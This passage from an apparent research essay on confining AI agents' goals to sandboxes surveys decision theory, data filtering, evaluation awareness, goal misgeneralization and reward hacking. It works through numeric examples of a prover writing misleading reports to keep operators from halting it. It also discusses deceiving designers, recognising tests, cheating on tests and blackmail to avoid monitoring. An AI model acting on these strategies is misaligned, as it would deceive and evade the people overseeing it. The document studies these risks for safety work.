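Giving helpers narrow goals also has a downside. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a house-building agent should not create a subsystem that cares only about stairs, and that a subsystem designed only to make money might suggest plans that destroy the world to make more. A helper told to "get lemma 4 into this file" has a confined goal without a causal limit, like Omohundro's chess robot. The prover gets no credit if the helper manipulates the operators, but its goal doesn't require it to prevent this either. Demski and Garrabrant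 note a similar gap in quantilization, where an agent picks at random from the best few of a trusted set of actions. The agent has no particular reason to build the same restraint into its successors.

An agent that relies on its later self may also put off an important task forever. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that naive reasoning about future versions of itself can let an agent do this in a model based on formal logic, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported in *New paper* (2014). A deadline should help, since at the last step the agent has no later version to leave the task to.

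### An action as evidence

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call AIXI's model dualistic and the alternative physicalistic. In a physicalistic model, the environment has a hidden state that can influence both the agent's actions and what it observes next. An action can therefore change the world and is also evidence about it.

A parasite that makes people fond of cats illustrates the difference between evidential and causal decision theory. Stroking a kitten is pleasant, but it suggests that one has the parasite. An agent following evidential decision theory uses the probability of the hidden state (infection) given the action, *P*(*s* | *a*), and so avoids stroking the kitten. An agent following causal decision theory uses *P*(*s*) and strokes it, because stroking doesn't cause infection.

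The same disagreement can arise in a sandbox. Suppose the operators tested a copy of the prover yesterday. If the copy wrote a misleading report, they set a timer to stop today's run after five hours, whatever the prover does. If it didn't, a misleading report from the prover today has the same effect as in the earlier example.

| What the prover does | Score without timer | Score with timer |
|---|---|---|
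| Works normally | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Writes the misleading report | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Suppose the copy makes the same choice as the prover 95% of the time. An evidential prover expects 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.78 from working normally and 0.386 from writing the report, so it works normally. A causal prover treats the timer as already settled and writes the report if it thinks the chance of a timer is below two-thirds.

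No arrow leads from today's decision to yesterday's test, so the path test shows no incentive to control the timer. For an evidential prover, the timer still affects which choice looks best. That happens to encourage honesty here, but as Everitt and colleagues note, agents running the same code can also use this kind of link to cooperate without coordinating. Two provers in separate sandboxes might do so, which is why the path test is reliable only for an agent that ignores such links.

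This framework can express part of a confined goal. The agent's utility is a sum over what it observes up to a fixed last step, so the goal has a deadline, and the agent doesn't care what happens afterward. But because utility depends only on observations, "a valid proof in this file" becomes "seeing a valid proof in this file", which is closer to a score goal and could be met by a false display.

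### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring remove the agent's boundary in two stages. First, the agent proposes its own next program at each step, but the environment determines which program it actually gets. An operator who edits the code then fits into the model like any other event. Next, they let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The designers choose only the initial program, up to a set length, and its value follows from

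*V*(history) = Σ *ρ*(*π* | history) × [*γ* × *u*(history, *π*) + *V*(history, *π*)]

Here *π* is the next state of the part of the world that the utility function takes as input, *ρ* is the probability that the environment produces it, *γ* is the weight on that time step and *u* is the utility. The formula has no separate term for an action. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the people who write the initial program really choose anything.

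One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program is one that finds ways to avoid them.

This is a confined goal stated without a boundary around the agent. The goal concerns only the heart, but the agent still has a stake in every glider that might hit the heart. A causally local goal is harder to state here, because without a boundary there are no separate actions, and a designer would need to redraw it before sorting the effects of those actions into approved and unapproved.

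The model can also represent people who treat an agent differently because they have read its code. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the code, every reward-seeking agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

The framework is so general that it predicts very little. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework includes no way to calculate *ρ*, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They study a smaller change to AIXI, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even a world that only repeats its last action back to it. A standard correction to its probabilities lets it learn deterministic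 worlds. Its goal is still reward, so a designer could specify a confined goal only through whatever produces the reward. The idea that the environment computes the agent remains in use. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer and the agent as a program it simulates.

### Goals about which computations run

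A physical theory describes particles and fields but doesn't identify any of them as the agent. A Cartesian agent therefore needs "bridge rules" to translate the state of the universe into its observations, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, propose an agent that doesn't need these rules. Each of its hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computer programs, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the physical world is running. The agent locates itself wherever its own program runs. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for cases where an agent can't assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and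 prepares for the worst one in the set.

In this theory, value depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. The theory therefore suits goals about simulated worlds. Kosoy and Appel define one such goal for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The goal depends on which parts of the game the universe has computed, and it isn't tied to a particular machine. Of the three kinds of chess goal, it is closest to a machine goal that allows any computer to finish the game.

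However, the definition handles interruptions badly, because it scores any uncomputed part of the game as if it had gone as badly as possible. A chess game halted at move twenty would count as a loss, even if White was about to win. This scoring follows a broader rule, the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one may prefer either colour, but it must rank seeing neither last and seeing both first.

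Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down, since its own death is the worst possible outcome for it. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to them. This seems unlikely for an agent that cares about the whole universe, but an agent with a confined goal could face it whenever its operators restart a computer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the principle the biggest limitation of the original theory and offers definitions that remove it. A designer could then describe an agent that doesn't mind being halted, but would still have to write a goal with that property.

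### An agent that may be in a simulation

An agent may be unsure which world it is in. Suppose the prover thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers will halt it immediately unless it writes in a certain style. In the real world, it estimates its chance of success at 0.80 without the style and 0.75 with it. In the simulation, it estimates its chance at 0 without the style and 0.85 with it, because the makers will then give it a full run.

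The prover therefore expects 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.76 if it uses the style and 0.72 if it doesn't. It would use the style at any probability above about 5.6%. The makers may not exist, but the prover now treats them as operators because they could see its work and end the run.

One way to discourage an agent from bargaining with distant agents it can't contact is to let a random event decide whether it is switched on, and to credit it only with what it gains from being switched on. Distant agents can't observe the event, so they would offer the same deal whether or not the agent was switched on, and the gain from the deal cancels out. This doesn't work against the makers of a simulation containing the agent, who can see the event because it happens inside their simulation.

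A designer could instead write the known laws of physics into the goal, so that nothing counts in a world that breaks them. The prover would then ignore the makers, but it would be useless if it really were in a simulation, even if it had strong evidence of this. A milder version multiplies the score by a measure of how realistic the world is. With a factor of 0.1 for the simulation, complying is worth about 0.68 and refusing is still worth 0.72, so the prover refuses. This remedy fits badly with sandboxes, because an agent designed to live in a virtual world is in a simulation, and the discount would apply to the world where it is supposed to work.

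Kosoy and Appel describe a more elaborate danger. A superintelligent AI called Kappa uses a Cartesian framework and favours simple hypotheses. Another agent, Mu, lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings in a way that needs only very simple bridge rules. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 20 bits shorter than the true one, Kappa's initial odds favour the simulation by about a million to one. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality when Kappa will respond with an irreversible action that suits Mu.

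The attack is speculative because it works only if Kappa can predict in some detail what Mu wants. Kosoy and Appel think physicalist agents would still be vulnerable to it, but without bridge rules the false hypothesis would lose its overwhelming advantage. The simpler case is more pressing for a designer, because developers already run agents in simulated tests, and an agent that suspects it is in one has a reason to consider what the testers want.

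### When an approximate boundary is good enough

An ordinary chess engine has none of these problems. Everitt and colleagues call the dualistic assumption accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework might be a step backward for narrow AI, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory gives the same results as the Cartesian one when a boundary exists, provided the computer's other programs don't depend on what the agent would do.

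A designer can therefore treat the boundary as a factual claim about a particular system and check it. The claim is roughly true if the agent can't read or change its own weights, can't start copies or helpers, receives no updates during the run, and isn't dealing with anyone who bases decisions on a model of it. A prover with locked weights and no network connection, whose output goes only to a proof checker, could come close to meeting these conditions for a ten-hour run. Testing a copy beforehand breaks the last condition, but a cleaner boundary isn't a good enough reason to skip testing.

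A coding agent with a command line is much further from the ideal. It may be able to edit the script that launches it, leave notes for its next session and start other agents. The designer can remove some of these abilities and add arrows to the causal diagram for the rest. A boundary that is accurate enough for a weak agent may still fail for a stronger one on the same machine, if the stronger one can work out how the machine runs it and who has access to the machine.

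## Limiting what the agent knows about the outside

A planner acts on an outside dependency only if its model of the world includes that dependency. Another way to make a confined goal safe in practice may therefore be to keep the agent from learning about such dependencies.

The theorem prover from the earlier example faces a 20% risk that its operators will stop it after five hours. If it doesn't know that anybody can stop it, it expects to score 0.90 by working and 0.88 by spending half an hour on a misleading report, so it works. It never considers influencing its operators, even though the report would have raised its expected score from 0.80 to 0.88 once the risk of being stopped is counted.

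The prover's ignorance doesn't have to be complete. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to having operators like these, who would respond to a report in this way. Its chance of success is then 0.9 − 0.1*q* if it works and 0.88 if it writes the report, so it keeps working as long as *q* is below 20%. A lower *q* is enough to make the prover interfere if doing so reduces its chance of success by less. If the report took a minute and cut that chance only to 89.9%, the prover would write it once *q* passed 1%.

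### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan of this kind called STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which examine what a neural network computes internally, to check that the model doesn't represent anything outside its sandbox. They mainly want to keep the model from learning about people, because without a detailed picture of human behaviour it would be much worse at tricking its operators.

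Hubinger asks of every proposal whether its training objective would be safe if a model really pursued it, and he thinks STEM AI's probably would not be. The best possible solver of STEM problems would have convergent instrumental goals that put it at odds with people, much like Omohundro's chess robot. The plan's safety therefore depends on the model thinking only about its sandbox. Hubinger says even this isn't quite enough, because such a model could still build another model that considers the outside. For example, a prover might write a general-purpose search program to look for lemmas. He suggests either preventing the model from doing any optimisation of its own or ensuring that any it does is myopic. He hopes the lack of human models would make both easier, since a model that has to represent agents may be more likely to become one.

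He also asks whether developers could afford the method and whether the result would be useful enough. In 2020 it was unclear how well machine learning would do on scientific problems compared with language. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took the opposite approach, training its latest model on hundreds of subject areas together, and reports gains in all of them in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A developer who trains on science alone gives up whatever the other subjects contribute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) presents evidence that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to improve on training on unfiltered web text. Those filters are meant to raise a model's quality, not to keep it ignorant, but the finding suggests that discarding text can make a model less capable.

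Hubinger thinks protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic benefits and perhaps cures for major diseases. But STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help with alignment research, because that work requires thinking about people. STEM AI could make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. He mentions that whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) might help, though he is unsure, and emulation would also put a person inside the sandbox.

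### Agents that don't know their own goal

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a different kind of ignorance. An "oblivious" agent can use part of its utility function but can't look inside it. It submits a possible state of the world to a sealed program and gets back a score. It forgets the score of a state once it has chosen to aim for it, and it can't deliberately delete anything from its memory. Its total utility is

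*u*′(*s*) − *k*

where *u*′ is the hidden score for state *s* and *k* is a penalty for what the agent knows about the hidden function.

The penalty gives the agent a reason to do what its designers want, whatever the hidden function rewards. If it misbehaves, they will explain what it did wrong, and the agent will learn something about the function from their explanation. Suppose an exploit scores 10, the intended behaviour scores 6, and a correction lowers the agent's utility by 5. If the designers are certain to correct the exploit, it yields only 5, so the agent does better by working out what they would approve of and doing that.

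The agent could also try to deceive its designers. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the exploit is worth 10 − 5(1 − *p*), which is more than 6 once *p* exceeds 20%. Garcia replies that unless the agent is certain of success, designers can set a penalty large enough to make honesty the better choice. But they must choose the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at deception. With a penalty of 40, the agent deceives them once it is more than 90% confident of success, and with a penalty of 400, once it is more than 99% confident.

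An oblivious agent also needs a good understanding of its designers, which STEM AI withholds. Garcia concedes that changing the designers' intentions may be the agent's best strategy, and that experiments were probably not yet possible because no agent understood other minds well enough. The design seems counterproductive for a confined goal, because an oblivious prover would have the ordinary prover's reason to manipulate its operators and also a reason to keep them from telling it things.

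### What an agent can infer

A developer who removes every sentence about people from an agent's training data may still leave enough clues for the agent to infer that people exist. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes language models that recovered facts their training data never stated. One worked out from scattered hints that an unnamed city was Paris. Others learned from individual flips whether a coin was biased. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned earlier about fictitious chatbots to infer which one had produced a set of examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that all the models it covers had limited ability to combine training facts into new knowledge. All these models are old, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current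 model would miss.

Their successes also don't show whether an agent trained on mathematics alone could do the same. GPT-4o already knew what a chatbot was and only had to pick the right one, whereas this agent would have to come up with the idea of an operator by itself.

The agent would still have a good deal of evidence about the outside. Somebody chose its problems, arranged them from easy to hard and wrote the numbers in base ten. Engineering problems involve bridges and processors, which suggest that there are beings who cross rivers and run programs. An agent able to make discoveries in physics could probably conclude that somebody had written its textbook. Without any knowledge of human psychology, it would find it much harder to work out what would make that person keep a run going. STEM AI would protect its operators best by withholding that knowledge.

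### What trial and error can find

Keeping an agent ignorant of the outside prevents only interference that depends on a plan. The evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby PCs without having a model of anything, and training can produce similar behavior in an agent.

Suppose developers train the prover over thousands of runs, and the operators normally halt a fifth of them. In some runs the prover by chance writes reassuring phrases in its log, and the operators let all those runs continue. If the phrases take no time to write, these runs succeed 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the others. Training reinforces whatever tends to precede success, so the prover learns to write the phrases without knowing that anyone reads them. A transparency tool that searched for thoughts about people would find none. The developers could prevent this particular problem by halting training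 runs at random, so that nothing the prover writes affects whether it is halted.

Training can also lead a model to think explicitly about supervision. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that "metagaming" reasoning, in which a model considers how people are testing or overseeing it, emerged in OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning aimed only at its capabilities. However, o3 had already learned about people from ordinary text, which weakens this finding as evidence against STEM AI.

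### How well developers can withhold knowledge

Developers can keep some knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the large body of text it first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the main training text by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a list. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

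The filtered models did no better than chance when evaluating possible answers one at a time, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge. Even after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, they had much less knowledge of the filtered-out material than an unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

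In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medical content, removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for filtering at scale, but leading models are now much larger than the ones tested. Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest filtered model.

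Moonshot's own attempt had a much smaller effect. The company wanted to limit hacking with K3.1 Pro because it was about to publish the model's weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

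According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Removing both left most of the ability in place, probably because someone who understands a large program well is already close to finding its flaws. The removal also came late, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training.

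O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which only a small share of documents contain, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, filtering is a poor way to hide the existence of operators, because people give orders, change their minds and switch off machines in novels, manuals and news reports. A filter would have to discard most ordinary writing. Small amounts of text that a filter misses can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents.

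A designer might instead try to teach the agent something false, such as that nobody can stop its run. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar method with biology by adding documents full of errors to the training data. The documents did little to suppress real knowledge, and they often improved the test scores of models trained on filtered data. The researchers suspect that the errors were too disconnected to form a coherent false belief and that the documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

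### Useful work brings the outside back

A theorem prover may need only its axioms and a conjecture, but most work people would pay for involves other people. A model that designs a drug needs information about patients, and one that writes software needs information about what its users want.

An operator can supply the missing knowledge for one task, but the agent then has it while doing that task. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and preceded each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test despite lacking the knowledge themselves. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, stopped them from using the passages, but it no longer worked once the experimenters also trained the models on the withheld subject.

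This can help a company that sells access to a model, because the company can give sensitive documents only to customers it trusts. But it is a drawback for anyone relying on a prover's ignorance, because a single uploaded email about the laboratory's shutdown procedure could reveal what years of filtering had hidden.

### Models that recognise tests

Current language models already know a lot about the people outside their tasks. One sign is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test has some idea that somebody wants to find out how it behaves and may act on what they learn.

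Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They asked 12 models to tell the tests from ordinary use, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and developers have since released stronger models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in an earlier study by Needham and colleagues still scored below a simple human baseline.

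A model may be less likely to notice that it is being tested when nobody asks. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise spontaneously, assuming that the models answer honestly. But some models say unprompted that they suspect a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

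The same paper reports that all the models it covers distinguish tests from ordinary use somewhere in their internal processing, so researchers can use transparency tools to find this knowledge even in a model that doesn't mention it. But the researchers knew what to look for, whereas STEM AI requires a check for thoughts about anything outside the sandbox. Even evaluation awareness is hard to define. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from experiments on 37 open models that the term covers several different things. Li and colleagues' results support this. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when they asked about the motive behind the task, but usually did when they asked where the task came from.

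A model may also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on it. Experiments in which researchers tell a model that its target is real come closer to measuring this.

### How long ignorance lasts

Keeping a theorem prover ignorant of the outside world can protect its operators for the length of a run if it starts each run without memories of earlier ones, receives only formal problems and returns only proofs. This protection is much less dependable for a general assistant that reads its users' files, because any file might contain information about the outside world.

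This protection may also end without warning. The prover works exactly as before while its suspicion grows from nothing to 19%, but at 21% it writes the misleading report. Its operators could not learn from a thousand honest runs how close it was to that point, so they would have to look for the suspicion itself with transparency tools. The goal gives the prover no reason not to write the report once it knows enough, so a designer who can also remove the incentive to mislead should do so.

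Hiding particular facts about the operators is more realistic than hiding their existence. Few documents specify when the operators check the logs, what would alarm them, or which program stops the run, and the operators can change these details if they leak. An agent that knows somebody can stop it, but not when or how, is less likely to succeed in preventing it. That lower chance of success may be enough to deter the agent from trying if a failed attempt would get its run halted at once. But these details stay hidden only if the agent can't look them up, and a prover with a command line might find the stop program in a few seconds.

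## Training a goal that stays within its environment

Developers rarely write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They define a reward, and training changes the system until its behaviour gets a high reward. A designer who wants a confined goal can reward only what happens inside the sandbox, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will care about nothing else. Training corrects a system only in situations that come up during training, so it doesn't settle what the system will do with an option it never had then.

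### One reward, three goals

Suppose developers train an agent to play a simulated game for ten hours at a time. It wins once an hour, gets a point for each win, and can only play the game. At least three goals would produce this behaviour: winning this game, getting high scores anywhere, and completing whatever task somebody sets.

The developers then move the agent to a computer with a network connection. A server elsewhere runs a faster version of the game, and the agent could win there three times an hour after spending an hour breaking in. The operators have also asked it to sort files today instead of playing. If an hour of sorting counts as one completed task, the goals rank its options like this:

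| What the agent does | Win this game | Get high scores anywhere | Complete the task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: plays for ten hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Afterwards: plays for ten hours | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Afterwards: breaks into the server and plays there | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Afterwards: sorts files for ten hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As with the three chess goals, these would earn the same reward in training. The developers never gave points for winning on the server, but the agent never went there, so it never experienced winning there without getting points.

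Only the goal of winning this game is confined to its environment, and an agent with that goal ignores its operators' request. The goal of completing whatever task the agent is given suits the operators better today, but training hasn't determined whose instructions the agent should follow, and a stranger with access to it could also give it a task.

An agent that breaks into the server would be an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal its developers didn't mean to teach. This could happen even if the reward were exactly right for the game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also distinguishes a wrong reward from a wrong goal learned from a correct reward, and suggests that reward tampering can be a case of the second.

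### Coins, cheese and keys

The first experiments on this used small neural networks playing video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

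Two of their other games used mazes:

- An agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, it went to the corner anyway.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to get there. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

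A third game is closer to the problem of convergent instrumental goals. The agent got points for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. An agent trained in a sandbox could similarly come to value something that was merely useful there, such as a long run or extra computing power.

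The experimenters also found that one system can contain two different wrong goals. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. A designer who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

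*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes further cases in other kinds of system. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, and kept following when its guide took the wrong order and both lost points. A language model that had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum asked a redundant question when there were no unknowns. The paper also describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns to get people to click the button that merges its code into a project. This matches the intended goal of writing useful code as long as people click only when the code is good, but stops matching once the assistant can persuade them to click.

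These examples show that the failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because the experimenters went looking for it. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues mention many attempts that weren't good enough for the paper. For example, they tested whether a model trained to summarise news would invent facts when summarising essays that had none. It sometimes did, but it seemed to them to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

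### Putting the outside option into training

Langosco and colleagues partly fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much better at going for it. Varying the cheese's position also helped in the maze, but the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

The developers of the game-playing agent could likewise include a server in some training runs and give no points for wins on it. Suppose they do this in one run in 10,000. An agent that wants high scores anywhere loses all 10 points in that run, so its average score falls from 10 to 9.999. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the maximum, it may never correct this agent.

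*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training objective that would correct this. An agent's regret in an environment is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward it gets. The agent above has a regret of 10 in the runs with a server, however rare they are, so a method that minimises the worst-case regret would have to correct it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under training that approximately maximises average reward, but not under training that achieves the minimax regret objective. In experiments with small grid worlds, ordinary training on randomised levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires.

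To train an agent to stay within a sandbox, developers have to think of the server before they can add an imitation of it to training. Any imitation they add is also part of the training environment, so an agent could learn to leave imitation servers alone without learning anything about real ones. This problem matters more for a system that can recognise a test.

### Does short-sighted training remove the incentive?

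A designer could instead reward the agent only for the current step during training, hoping to make it temporally myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether that works.

In their main test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
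|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but leaves it a point worse off at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Since training counts only the current reward, the agent should learn to defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, which is what short-sighted training was supposed to prevent.

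Ordinary training almost always produced defectors. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune the learning process. It trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but in large populations the agents often cooperated. Copies that had cooperated were in a better position by the time the method compared scores, so more of them survived.

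This happened even when the method compared scores after every step, which is too soon to capture the later benefit of cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago too, and so benefits from its previous move. The same kind of correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly sees cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −½, which hides the advantage of defecting. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

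Their remedy is to move each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investments. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most cases, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system could pass a test that a better one would fail.

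These environments are tiny, but the same effect could arise in practice. A developer who trains 50 theorem provers with short-sighted rewards and keeps the one that finishes the most proofs has added a long-sighted selection step. If a few provers happen to reassure their operators and get longer runs as a result, they have time to finish more proofs, so the developer is more likely to keep one of them.

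### Cheating that spreads

Researchers have also recently studied what else changes when a language model learns to cheat in one environment. They call this cheating reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the system's designers would not want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can learn a general strategy of treating its evaluator as something separate from the task, to be satisfied by whatever means are easiest.

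Some experiments support this at the level of skills and habits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating at programming from 4.2% to 28.3%. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained to find loopholes in one set of simulated regulations also became good at finding them in two other sets. On each of those two sets, the best of these models found a share of the loopholes more than 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on that set.

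More worryingly, the model's conduct may get worse in ways unrelated to scores. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025 for models that had learned to cheat in the company's own programming environments. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by exiting the program before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into its code. The instructions hinted at these tricks.

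The models that learned to cheat were cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. They also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as one where they could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor them. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

The effect also depended on how the experimenters described the task. In some runs, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Models rewarded for the same tricks learned different things, apparently because of a few sentences in their instructions. This is good evidence that the reward inside an environment doesn't alone determine what a system learns about the world outside it.

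Jose and Stastny then trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents to teach it, before it learned to cheat, that cheating was acceptable. The model seemed to accept this and defended the idea even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Similar documents did work when they linked cheating to an unrelated preference for judging actions by their consequences. The researchers suspect that the documents can add a new association but struggle to override one the model already has. This should make a designer cautious about trusting a model that says it cares only about its sandbox, since it may be sincere and still have learned other lessons in training.

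The evidence on how far misconduct spreads is mixed. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with other open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They agreed in comments on their post that low rates of misconduct and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned. A designer who can't predict which result to expect can still take the fairly easy precaution of fixing the sandbox's loopholes before training. When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their environment without the exploits, those models had lower misconduct scores than the ones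 that learned to cheat.

### Do learned goals outgrow their environments?

The cases so far concern goals that differ from the intended one. A sandbox designer also needs to know whether a learned goal will be wider than its environment. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect that very capable systems will often learn such goals. They call a goal "broadly scoped" if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

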